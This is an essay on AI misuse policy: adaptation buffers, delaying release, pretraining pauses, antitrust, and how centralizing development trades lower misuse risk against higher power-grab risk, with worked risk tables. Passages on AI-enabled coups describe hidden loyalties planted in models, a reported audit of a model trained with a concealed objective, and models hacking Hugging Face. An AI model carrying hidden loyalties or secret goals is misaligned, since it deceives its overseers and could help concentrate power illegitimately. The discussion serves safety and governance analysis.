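In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

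Toner distinguishes controlling the most advanced models from controlling a fixed capability. Training the most advanced models keeps getting more expensive, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford it. But once a model can help a novice make a pathogen, reproducing that ability gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world where nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with enough soil. A permanent ban on a fixed capability would become more intrusive and less effective over time, so she would use temporary delays to prepare.

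Recent measurements suggest that the buffer is now well under a year. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found that models that can run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. These gaps are based on test scores, and an open model that matches a closed one on a test may still be less useful to an attacker.

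Suppose a closed model released on 1 January 2027 can do something dangerous. If open models lag by four to seven months, one could match it between May and August, and a home computer might run an equivalent by the end of the year. The ten weeks of hospital repairs in the earlier example would fit within even a four-month lag. A new vaccine that took nearly eleven months, as the first Covid-19 vaccines did, would arrive after the first open model with the same capability.

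Price also affects who can use a capability. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a task costs $10,000 today, it would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. The time to reach $100 is

log(10,000 ÷ 100) ÷ log(13) ≈ 1.8 years

A criminal with $10,000 could then afford a hundred attempts instead of one. But prices fall at very different rates for different tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 3.23-fold a year for one mathematics test and 24.5-fold for another. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take 3.9 years or 1.4 years. A lower price also doesn't remove a closed model's safeguards, so low prices and open availability are separate parts of the problem.

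Controls can lengthen a buffer by delaying the date when a capability becomes widely available, and better forecasting can lengthen it by letting preparations start sooner. If tests in October 2026 had predicted the January capability, defenders would have had seven to ten months without anyone delaying a release. Toner thought the buffer for help with known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

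She doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several dangerous capabilities could also arrive together. She limits the argument to misuse because societies have long experience adapting to the misuse of powerful tools, but none with machines more capable than people.

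### Four ways to slow diffusion

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and widens access as it learns more. The first users can be defenders, as in Project Glasswing. OpenAI tried an early form of this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes of the model between February and November while it looked for misuse. In August, two graduate students published their own replication of the largest size, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI's timetable controlled access only until someone else could afford to repeat the work. Staged release also achieves little if the developer widens access on fixed dates regardless of what early users find.

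Customer checks keep a capability on sale but restrict who can buy it. A company might let a verified hospital security team use a model's full hacking ability and give everyone else a version that refuses hacking requests. Cloud providers can also check who rents large numbers of chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American providers verify their foreign customers and report some large training projects. People can evade checks with stolen accounts and shell companies, and banned customers who keep returning under new names are a sign that the checks are failing. Checks don't work at all for a model that people run on their own computers.

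Export controls on chips mainly affect frontier AI development. Toner considers them useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build the clusters of perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips that frontier training needs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The gap is consistent with the controls working, but it doesn't show how large the gap would have been without them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports three bills to tighten American controls, including the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips.

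Limits on open weights could lengthen the buffer most directly, because published weights can't be recalled and users can remove the safeguards. A government could require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, or to wait until defenders had used an equivalent closed model for six months. But one country's rule wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. An American limit would not have delayed GLM-5.3, the open model that scored highest on Epoch AI's hacking index in October, because its developer, Z.ai, is Chinese.

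Keeping controls on dangerous AI capabilities in place indefinitely would take a great deal of work. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Delaying a model's publication by six months requires far less diplomacy and enforcement.

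### Why six weeks became two or three days

AI companies slow frontier development when they delay training their own models. Kahn (2026) mentions that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

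StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic paused to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams advancing the frontier to safety work. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale.

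The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher.

Starting one training run six weeks late delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Its staff can keep looking for better training methods and improving models they have already trained, and the postponed run can use whatever they learn.

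The delay could still be useful despite the small estimate. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the new model, the benefit doesn't depend on when other dangerous systems arrive. But outsiders can't easily check how the company uses the time. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. An evaluator inside the company could find out by comparing its training plans from before and after the decision.

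Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar criticism of Anthropic's earlier, temporary changes of pace. He told Fortune (2026) that the frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. He suggests starting with 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment. Lifland and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effects:

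| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week pretraining delay at Anthropic | 2 to 3 days | – |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research; 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | – | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones | – |

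A waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. The added delay is still limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. None of the estimates reaches the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland would prefer a longer wait or a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. The cap would also slow the work that continues during a pretraining delay.

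### The antitrust suit

Companies would find it easier to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. On 12 September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips involved, had dissented two days earlier.

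On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development.

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Similar public statements alone don't prove an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need evidence that the companies committed to something. If the companies did, good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because it believed cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition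 itself was unsafe.

AI companies' antitrust risk depends on how they slow down. Anthropic can decide on its own to postpone a training run. Competitors can lobby together for a law that would bind them all, because the courts generally protect joint appeals to government. Sharing a method for detecting deception in a model carries some risk, but much less than agreeing on training dates or the size of the next model. A frontier-wide pause without government involvement would require a private agreement of this riskier kind.

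Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know what regulators are likely to challenge, but customers could still sue. Under a broad exemption, companies could use safety as an excuse to hold back cheaper products. A waiver would be harder to abuse if it expired after a year and required companies to publish every agreement made under it.

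### How long a pause is worth having

Carlsmith's basic case for restraint is that safety research takes time. If a dangerous system will be ready in one year but the work to make it safe will take three, finishing that work first requires a two-year delay. AI systems may do much of the research, but they will also need time.

Waiting also has drawbacks, even if everyone keeps the agreement. People will die of diseases that safe, highly capable AI might have cured, and humanity will remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts these background risks at about 0.75% a year for an individual and 0.1% a year for humanity's future. He generously assumes that safe superintelligence would remove both entirely. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the background risk.

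Suppose the first year of a pause cuts the risk of AI catastrophe by two percentage points. That delay is good for both humanity's long-term survival and the life expectancy of people alive now. If a later year cuts the risk by half a point, the delay is still good for long-term survival but bad for the life expectancy of people alive now. Once a year's research cuts the risk by only 0.05 points, going ahead is better by both standards. A pause that continued until someone proved AI completely safe could therefore last too long.

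Carlsmith cites a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom that counts only people alive today and generally supports delays of a few years at most. Carlsmith also gives weight to future generations and concludes that a pause of at least a few years would be worthwhile if governments could start and stop it cleanly.

A pause in AI development becomes less effective over time because training methods keep improving. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If methods improved sixfold a year, the project with a tenth of the computing power would catch up in about 15 months. A pause might slow research on training methods by leaving fewer people and chips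 to do it, but inspectors would struggle to verify a ban on it. Carlsmith expects limits on computing power to hold for at least a few years but doubts that they could last for decades.

Lifland is more worried about stopping too soon. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants an immediate pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Much of their disagreement is about how quickly safety research can succeed, which nobody can yet measure well.

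Governments can prepare for a pause before deciding whether to pause. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how changes in AI development could make restraint harder later, even for governments that want it by then. This possibility strengthens Carlsmith's case for "building the brakes" now.

### How restraint can backfire

A pause can let less careful developers take the lead. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pauses and companies' safety policies, warns that rules with many loopholes could work like an honour system, in which people who worry about the risks leave AI development and the others race ahead. The average American lead over China is seven months, which roughly limits how long American companies could pause alone and stay ahead. A six-week delay by every American company would use about a fifth of that lead, and a one-year pause that China didn't join would more than erase it.

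Slowing AI development can also cause a backlash. Suppose a government stops all large training runs for a year because of one alarming test, and the test turns out to be faulty. Companies will have lost money, voters will have waited longer for better medicines, and the next warning will be harder to act on even if it is correct. Publishing the evidence and setting an end date beforehand would limit the damage.

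A badly designed pause could also let progress build up and then arrive all at once when the pause ends. *We're Not Ready* describes a temporary ban on large training runs that leaves developers free to improve their methods and buy more chips. If the efficiency of methods and the supply of chips each doubled every year, developers could use 16 times as much effective computing power after a two-year ban as before it. Institutions that had spent two years with familiar models would then face several generations of progress in a few months. Rapid growth in unused chips and unpublished methods during a pause would be a warning sign. Instead of a single pause, Carlsmith suggests setting a safety standard for each new level of capability, with a way to approve models that meet it, so that development resumes in steps.

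International restraint may also concentrate power, as Carlsmith warns.

### The case for wide access

Wide access to AI models can make people safer. A researcher with a model's weights can study its internal calculations, retrain it and repeat the experiment years later, while a customer of a closed model can do only what the company allows. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) lists easier collaboration and the freedom to adapt models among the advantages of open weights. A small hospital could run an open model on its own computers to check its network for weaknesses without sending the details to anyone else.

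Staged release can give defenders some of this benefit without giving attackers the weights, but someone has to choose which defenders get early access. Whoever chooses can easily identify large software companies but may overlook a water company in a poor country or a volunteer who maintains one important program. Attackers will look for such targets once they have the same tools. Early-access programmes should therefore publish how outsiders can apply and how many applicants they reject.

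Developers may also be able to publish a model without publishing its most dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of small open models. The models kept their other abilities, and they still performed poorly on dangerous biology after further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text about it. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering training data is also much less promising for hacking, because a model that can't recognize software flaws can't help repair them.

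## When centralization curbs misuse but makes power grabs easier

Restricting an AI model means someone has to decide who may build or use it, and tighter restrictions leave that decision to fewer people. A government can centralize control in this way through a licensing law, a treaty, a merger or a takeover. Centralization protects against misuse but adds to the risk of a power grab, and these two effects have to be weighed against each other.

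### What fewer developers make easier

A few developers are easier to secure than many. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance per year of losing a dangerous model to thieves or releasing one by mistake. If those chances are independent, the annual chance that at least one developer does so is 2% with one developer, 9.6% with five and 33% with twenty. Good regulation can lower the risk by a similar amount without reducing the number of developers. If it cut each developer's annual chance to 0.4%, the combined chance for five would be about 2%, the same as for one unregulated developer.

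Centralization also makes it simpler to inspect AI development and to slow it down. Twenty inspectors in one laboratory could get to know every team, but if they were spread across twenty companies, each would have to cover a whole company alone. A lone national developer can pause without a domestic competitor overtaking it, and without needing an agreement with competitors that could break antitrust law.

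But a country with one developer also has fewer rivals who could match an abusive project, fewer outside experts who could recognise what it was doing, and fewer people whose refusal could stop it. Such checks mattered in South Korea on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and soldiers flew to the National Assembly by helicopter. Opposition politicians climbed fences to get in, and people filmed the soldiers on their phones. The special forces commander later testified that he had disobeyed an order from Yoon to drag lawmakers out, though Yoon denied giving it. The 190 members who reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, which ended about six hours after it began. If Yoon had commanded a few hundred obedient drones, they might have sealed the building before the 151 members needed for the vote got inside.

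### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for accepting much stronger central control comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. In Bostrom's main example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method, and no government could confiscate all the glass.

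According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

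- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
- Governments have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

If one person in a million belonged to that last group, it would have about 8,000 members. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter them, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could change human motives enough to help. That leaves the first two features to change. Extremely effective policing would deal with individuals, and strong global governance would deal with states that had reason to strike first or to refuse safeguards.

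Bostrom describes how the most intense form of such policing might work. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would monitor the recordings, and officers would step in when someone started preparing an attack. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP. Waiting until the danger is obvious might not work, because the system would take years to build and the warning could come only days ahead.

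Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question and gives no overall verdict on whether to build a surveillance system or world government. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative, and even an unused surveillance system creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". But he thinks a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic.

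Critics have disputed the premises. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development isn't inevitable. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. The point about motives is a good one, but one person in a hundred million would still be 80 people, which is enough if one of them could cause a catastrophe alone. Halting technological development everywhere would also require much the same global enforcement that worries the critics.

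For AI, the hypothesis supports drastic control only over capabilities that let a few people do enormous harm that no affordable defence can limit. Better air filters and vaccines therefore weaken the case for monitoring everyone.

### How AI could replace a plotter's accomplices

People who seize a state have always needed many others to help them or stand aside. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove that need.

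In the simplest case, an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey its head. If a finance minister tells 5,000 tax inspectors to audit only the opposition's donors, some will refuse and at least one will probably report the order to a newspaper. AI inspectors loyal to the minister would carry out the audits without reporting the order.

Loyalties can also be hidden. A saboteur might plant one in a model during training, and the model could pass it on if it helped build its successors. Someone might therefore tamper with a company's research model years before any army used its successors, and by then the evidence of tampering might be gone.

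The remaining route to a power grab is exclusive access, where a small group keeps the best models for itself and uses them to plan, hack, persuade or design weapons, while the courts and the police have only older models. Exclusive access matters most if AI automates AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become a very large difference in ability.

A single national project makes all three easier. Most ministries would probably use its models, so one hidden loyalty could affect all of them. No competitor would push it to sell its best systems instead of keeping them. An attempted power grab may also raise the risk of losing control of AI. A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily have humans keep it in check, which would give a misaligned system its best opportunity.

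Nobody has carried out a coup this way. The evidence for the risk comes from how past coups worked and from experiments showing that developers can hide behaviour in a model, so any estimate of its size is a guess.

### Many developers, a few, or one

| | Many developers | A few regulated developers | One national or international project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft and misuse | The weakest developer is the way in | Depends on the standards and inspections | Easiest to guard, but the most tempting target |
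| Slowing down | Almost everyone has to agree | A regulator can set one limit for all | One decision, unless a rival state speeds up |
| Spotting a hidden loyalty | Many outsiders can test and compare models | Competitors and the regulator can look | Mostly up to the project's own staff |
| Resisting an abuse | Others have comparable AI | Others have comparable AI if the gap stays small | Others have what the project gives them |

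Hadshar and Davidson had already compared having several Western AGI projects with having just one in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research organization Forethought. They considered racing, security and concentrated power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, but this probably wouldn't help much, because regulation can restrain a race and competition gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems and to look responsible. Centralizing could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the West's chips might lengthen the American lead enough to allow a pause, or China might respond with a single project of its own. It would also be politically harder to stop a project at the crucial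 moment if it had been founded to beat China.

The effect of centralization on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but foreign spies would try harder and might start earlier. Some weaknesses also grow with an organization's size. For example, a larger organization has more employees a spy could bribe.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power, because it would have no Western competitor and the public would probably get less access to advanced AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, since it would not have to share access to the president with other projects. Designers could write checks and balances into its charter, but its leaders could reverse these more easily than they could escape competition from a rival project.

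They think centralizing would probably do more harm than good, though they call the question very unclear. They might be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, or if regulation failed to restrain competing companies. They also put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than the estimates of many people who worry about it. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

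They reject the claim that centralization is inevitable. They argue that rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but that there is room for at least two if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Fear could still lead to centralization even if more than one project would be profitable. In a hypothetical scenario in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an American company's AI learns in 2029 to do AI research as well as human scientists. With Chinese rivals months behind, the US government merges all American development into one project.

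An international project might reduce the danger that one country ends up in charge. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours one run by a coalition of democracies. Compared with regulated private companies, such a project would probably reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment, but also bring more bureaucracy, less innovation and more concentrated power.

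Carlsmith explains why restraint between countries tends to centralize AI but restraint within one country needn't. The US Federal Aviation Administration decides whether aircraft are safe without building them, and Boeing doesn't have to share its designs with competitors. An AI regulator could work the same way. The United States and China, however, have no neutral body that both would trust with their most sensitive methods. They might share everything in a joint project, or one might use military superiority to impose limits on the other. Carlsmith worries especially about the second outcome, even if the dominant side is a democracy. He accepts that restraint could also make power grabs less likely, by giving countries time to adapt their checks and balances to AI.

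Private companies can concentrate power too. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology this dangerous can't be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer disagrees in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership. Nationalization would transfer the models from executives, who have no army, to a government that does. This would make a coup by a company less likely but raise the risk of a coup by a president, which I think is the greater danger in most countries.

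Other critics want to stop AI from coming under a few controllers of either kind. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) takes the threat of AI-assisted weapons seriously but calls centralized access one of the least examined assumptions in the debate. It proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, notes that America did have Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, but that people later decided the loss of freedom hadn't been worth it. It argues that nobody, including a well-behaved AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. Both argue for a general direction, but neither settles what to do about a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

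### A measure that halves misuse and still raises total risk

The invented baseline for the five pathways gave a 12.4% chance of catastrophe over twenty years. Suppose a government now merges its frontier developers into one project (the new numbers are invented too):

| Pathway | Now | One project | Why it changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | 4% | 3.5% | No domestic race, so more time for tests |
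| Misuse | 3% | 1.5% | Fewer models to steal and stricter access |
| Accidents | 1% | 1% | Grids and hospitals use AI much as before |
| Great-power war | 2% | 2.5% | A rival sees a bid for dominance |
| Power grab | 3% | 5% | Fewer rivals, witnesses and people who can refuse |
| Total, if the pathways are independent | 12.4% | 12.8% | |

The new total is 1 − (0.965 × 0.985 × 0.99 × 0.975 × 0.95), or 12.8%. This is slightly higher than before, even though the risk from two pathways fell, one of them by half. If the catastrophes overlapped completely, so that only the most likely one counted, the total would rise from 4% to 5%.

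The single project breaks even with today's total risk when its risk of a power grab is about 4.5%. The chance of escaping the other four catastrophes is 0.917 under the project, and the chance of escaping all five today is 0.876. Dividing 0.876 by 0.917 gives 0.955, which is the chance of avoiding a power grab that the project needs to break even. Holding the risk of a power grab to 4% would bring the total risk down to 11.9%.

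People who start from different beliefs get different answers. In the first four rows below, each risk changes by the same proportion as in the table above. The last two rows change the effect on one pathway.

| Belief | Total now | Total with one project | Break-even power-grab risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 12.4% | 12.8% | 4.5% |
| Misuse starts at 9% | 17.8% | 15.5% | 7.6% |
| Loss of control starts at 20% | 27.0% | 25.5% | 6.9% |
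| Power grab starts at 6% | 15.1% | 17.4% | 7.4% |
| A faster race with China raises loss of control to 4.5% | 12.4% | 13.7% | 3.5% |
| Power will concentrate anyway, so the project raises power-grab risk only from 5% to 5.5% | 14.2% | 13.3% | 6.5% |

Even if they agree about every mechanism, someone who most fears bioterrorism or runaway AI can reasonably support the project, while someone who most fears dictatorship can reasonably oppose it. Saeri and colleagues' expert panel gave power centralization and AI-enabled attacks similar chances of ending in catastrophe, so its estimates don't settle the disagreement.

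### Designs that divide power

Several designs try to keep the security of centralization without giving anyone unchecked control.

| Design | How it could fail | An early sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split authority | One leader chooses all the keyholders | Emergency overrides become routine |
| Several approved developers | One pulls far ahead, or all depend on one government customer | Nobody new wins approval, and companies keep their best models in-house for longer |
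| Access for courts and legislatures | They get weaker models, or the executive can cut them off | Their requests go unanswered for months |
| Published rules for model behaviour | The military gets a version with different rules | Officials won't say whether exceptions exist |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Auditors test a different copy from the one in use | Auditors miss loyalties that testers planted on purpose |
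| Expiry dates | Legislators renew the project without examining it | The project signs contracts that run past its end date |

The international project that Forethought proposes is a detailed example of split authority. It is modelled on Intelsat, the group of countries that ran early communications satellites. It would have nine founding members, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Releasing a model's weights would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders, so the United States would need five partners, and the other founders could not approve a release without it. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and leaders of all nine would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

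A model has to be decrypted to run, and half the data centres would be in the United States, so American soldiers could in principle seize a working copy. The switches are meant to prevent that, but they would help only if they still worked after the soldiers arrived. Partners should test them without warning, and would have good reason to worry if a host government kept postponing the test.

Approving several developers preserves competition. To stop the leader from pulling too far ahead, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power (a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips). Alternatively, one closely supervised project could do only the pretraining and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. An army could also buy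 from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems wouldn't affect every drone. America's de facto licensing system could become one with several approved developers, but without published criteria, officials could also use it to favour a friendly company.

Courts and legislatures need capable AI of their own to check an executive that has it. A legislative committee could use a good model to search two million procurement records, far more than its staff could read, for a secret drone contract. The committee's computers should have a budget separate from the executive's, because an executive that pays for them can switch them off. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) combines oversight bodies that can demand evidence with publicly owned AI infrastructure, so that governments and citizens don't depend entirely on companies.

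Published rules can forbid a model from helping with a coup, whoever asks. *AI-enabled coups* recommends such rules, but they are difficult to word. Yoon was South Korea's lawful president, and the constitution lets the president declare martial law, so a drone told to obey lawful orders might have closed the assembly. A better rule would name the act it forbids, such as preventing legislators from meeting or voting. The government must also accept the rule, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that some governments won't.

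Auditors can find a model's hidden objective if they have enough access to the model and its training data. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. An auditor without that access can therefore offer little reassurance. The objective also affected the model's ordinary behaviour, and a loyalty that became active only during a constitutional crisis would be harder to find.

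An expiry date forces leaders to justify a project again. Carlsmith suggests such clauses for international restraint, and the Forethought treaty would last until five years after the development of AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. Temporary powers have a discouraging record. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance provisions an end date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. A project may also become impossible to dissolve within five years of having AGI. If legislators released its money and chips one year at a time, they could withhold them while they still had more power than the project.

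Under all six designs, a project might ignore its checks once it had enormous power. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that convincingly explains what would stop it. Checks that physically prevent an action are better than promises not to take it, and all checks should be in place before the project builds its most capable models.

### When spreading AI out has the opposite problem

Decentralization can lower the risk of a power grab while raising the risks that centralization reduces. As Sienicki and Sienicki put it, neither approach is "automatically safe", and the outcome depends on who can hold decision-makers to account and contest their decisions.

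Wide access can raise total risk even when it makes a power grab less likely. Suppose it cuts the risk of a power grab from 3% to 2% but raises the risks of misuse and loss of control to 4.5% each. Total risk would rise from 12.4% to 13.3%. With those increases, wide access would lower total risk only if it cut the risk of a power grab to below 1%.

Competition among many developers may also not last. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another, but warns that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could give the leader unprecedented power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. A country that relied on competition alone would then have accepted more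 misuse and still ended up with one dominant company and no rules for controlling it.

Publishing weights and centralizing development are both hard to undo, because nobody can recall the weights and a ruler with a monopoly on advanced AI is unlikely to give it up. This favors having a few regulated developers while the risk estimates are so uncertain, since a government could still merge them later or let more in. The government would have to watch the gap between the leading developer and the rest, because a developer two years ahead would already be close to a single project.

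## Combining safeguards that depend on one another

A government that licenses a few AI developers will probably also want to protect hospitals from hackers, stockpile medicine and negotiate with rival states. Each of these measures can change how well the others work, and testing them one at a time doesn't reveal those effects.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive a global catastrophe and recover. A threat has to get through all three to cause extinction, so the probability of extinction is

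p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction.

Halving any of these chances halves p, so planners should look for the one that is cheapest to halve. Suppose c is 10%, g is 40% and e is 2%, which makes p 0.08%. Lowering e by one percentage point cuts p to 0.04%, but lowering c by one point cuts it only to 0.072%. The cheapest improvements in any layer eventually run out, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large budget across all three layers. A small budget may do more good if it is spent on one layer.

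They make an exception for a safeguard whose chance of failing is close to 100% and very hard to reduce. A large asteroid would do global damage at once, so money is better spent on deflecting it or securing food than on response. A sudden AI takeover might leave almost as little time to respond. An AI trying to kill everyone could also anticipate people's survival plans, so prevention matters most on that pathway.

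| Layer | Candidate conditions that mainly work there |
| --- | --- |
| Prevention | Stable relations, information security, authority limits, slower development and spread, AI that repairs software |
| Response | Joint action by states, government visibility, AI that detects attacks, most of societal resilience |
| Resilience | Food production and other parts of societal resilience that would still work after a global catastrophe |

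Some conditions belong in more than one layer. Government visibility, for example, also helps prevention if officials act on a report before a model is released. Hospital generators and grid restarts count as response here because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "resilience" only for surviving a global catastrophe. The last layer therefore contains only part of one of the eight conditions. Power grabs fit the scheme badly because a dictator can ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. On that pathway, the last layer would be people's ability to restore legitimate government.

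### When the layers fail together

Suppose each layer stops 80% of threats. If the layers fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of threats get through. But if a shared cause disables all three layers 5% of the time, the figure is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 5.8%

which is about seven times as many. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, gives the same formula for two barriers in a study of safety at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. When each barrier is reliable by itself, even a small shared cause can account for most of the remaining failures.

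| Change (all numbers invented) | Threats that get through |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.8% |
| A fourth layer stops 80% of threats but has the same weakness | 5.2% |
| Each of the three layers stops 90% | 5.1% |
| The shared cause strikes half as often | 3.3% |
| A fourth layer stops only 50% but doesn't have the weakness | 2.9% |

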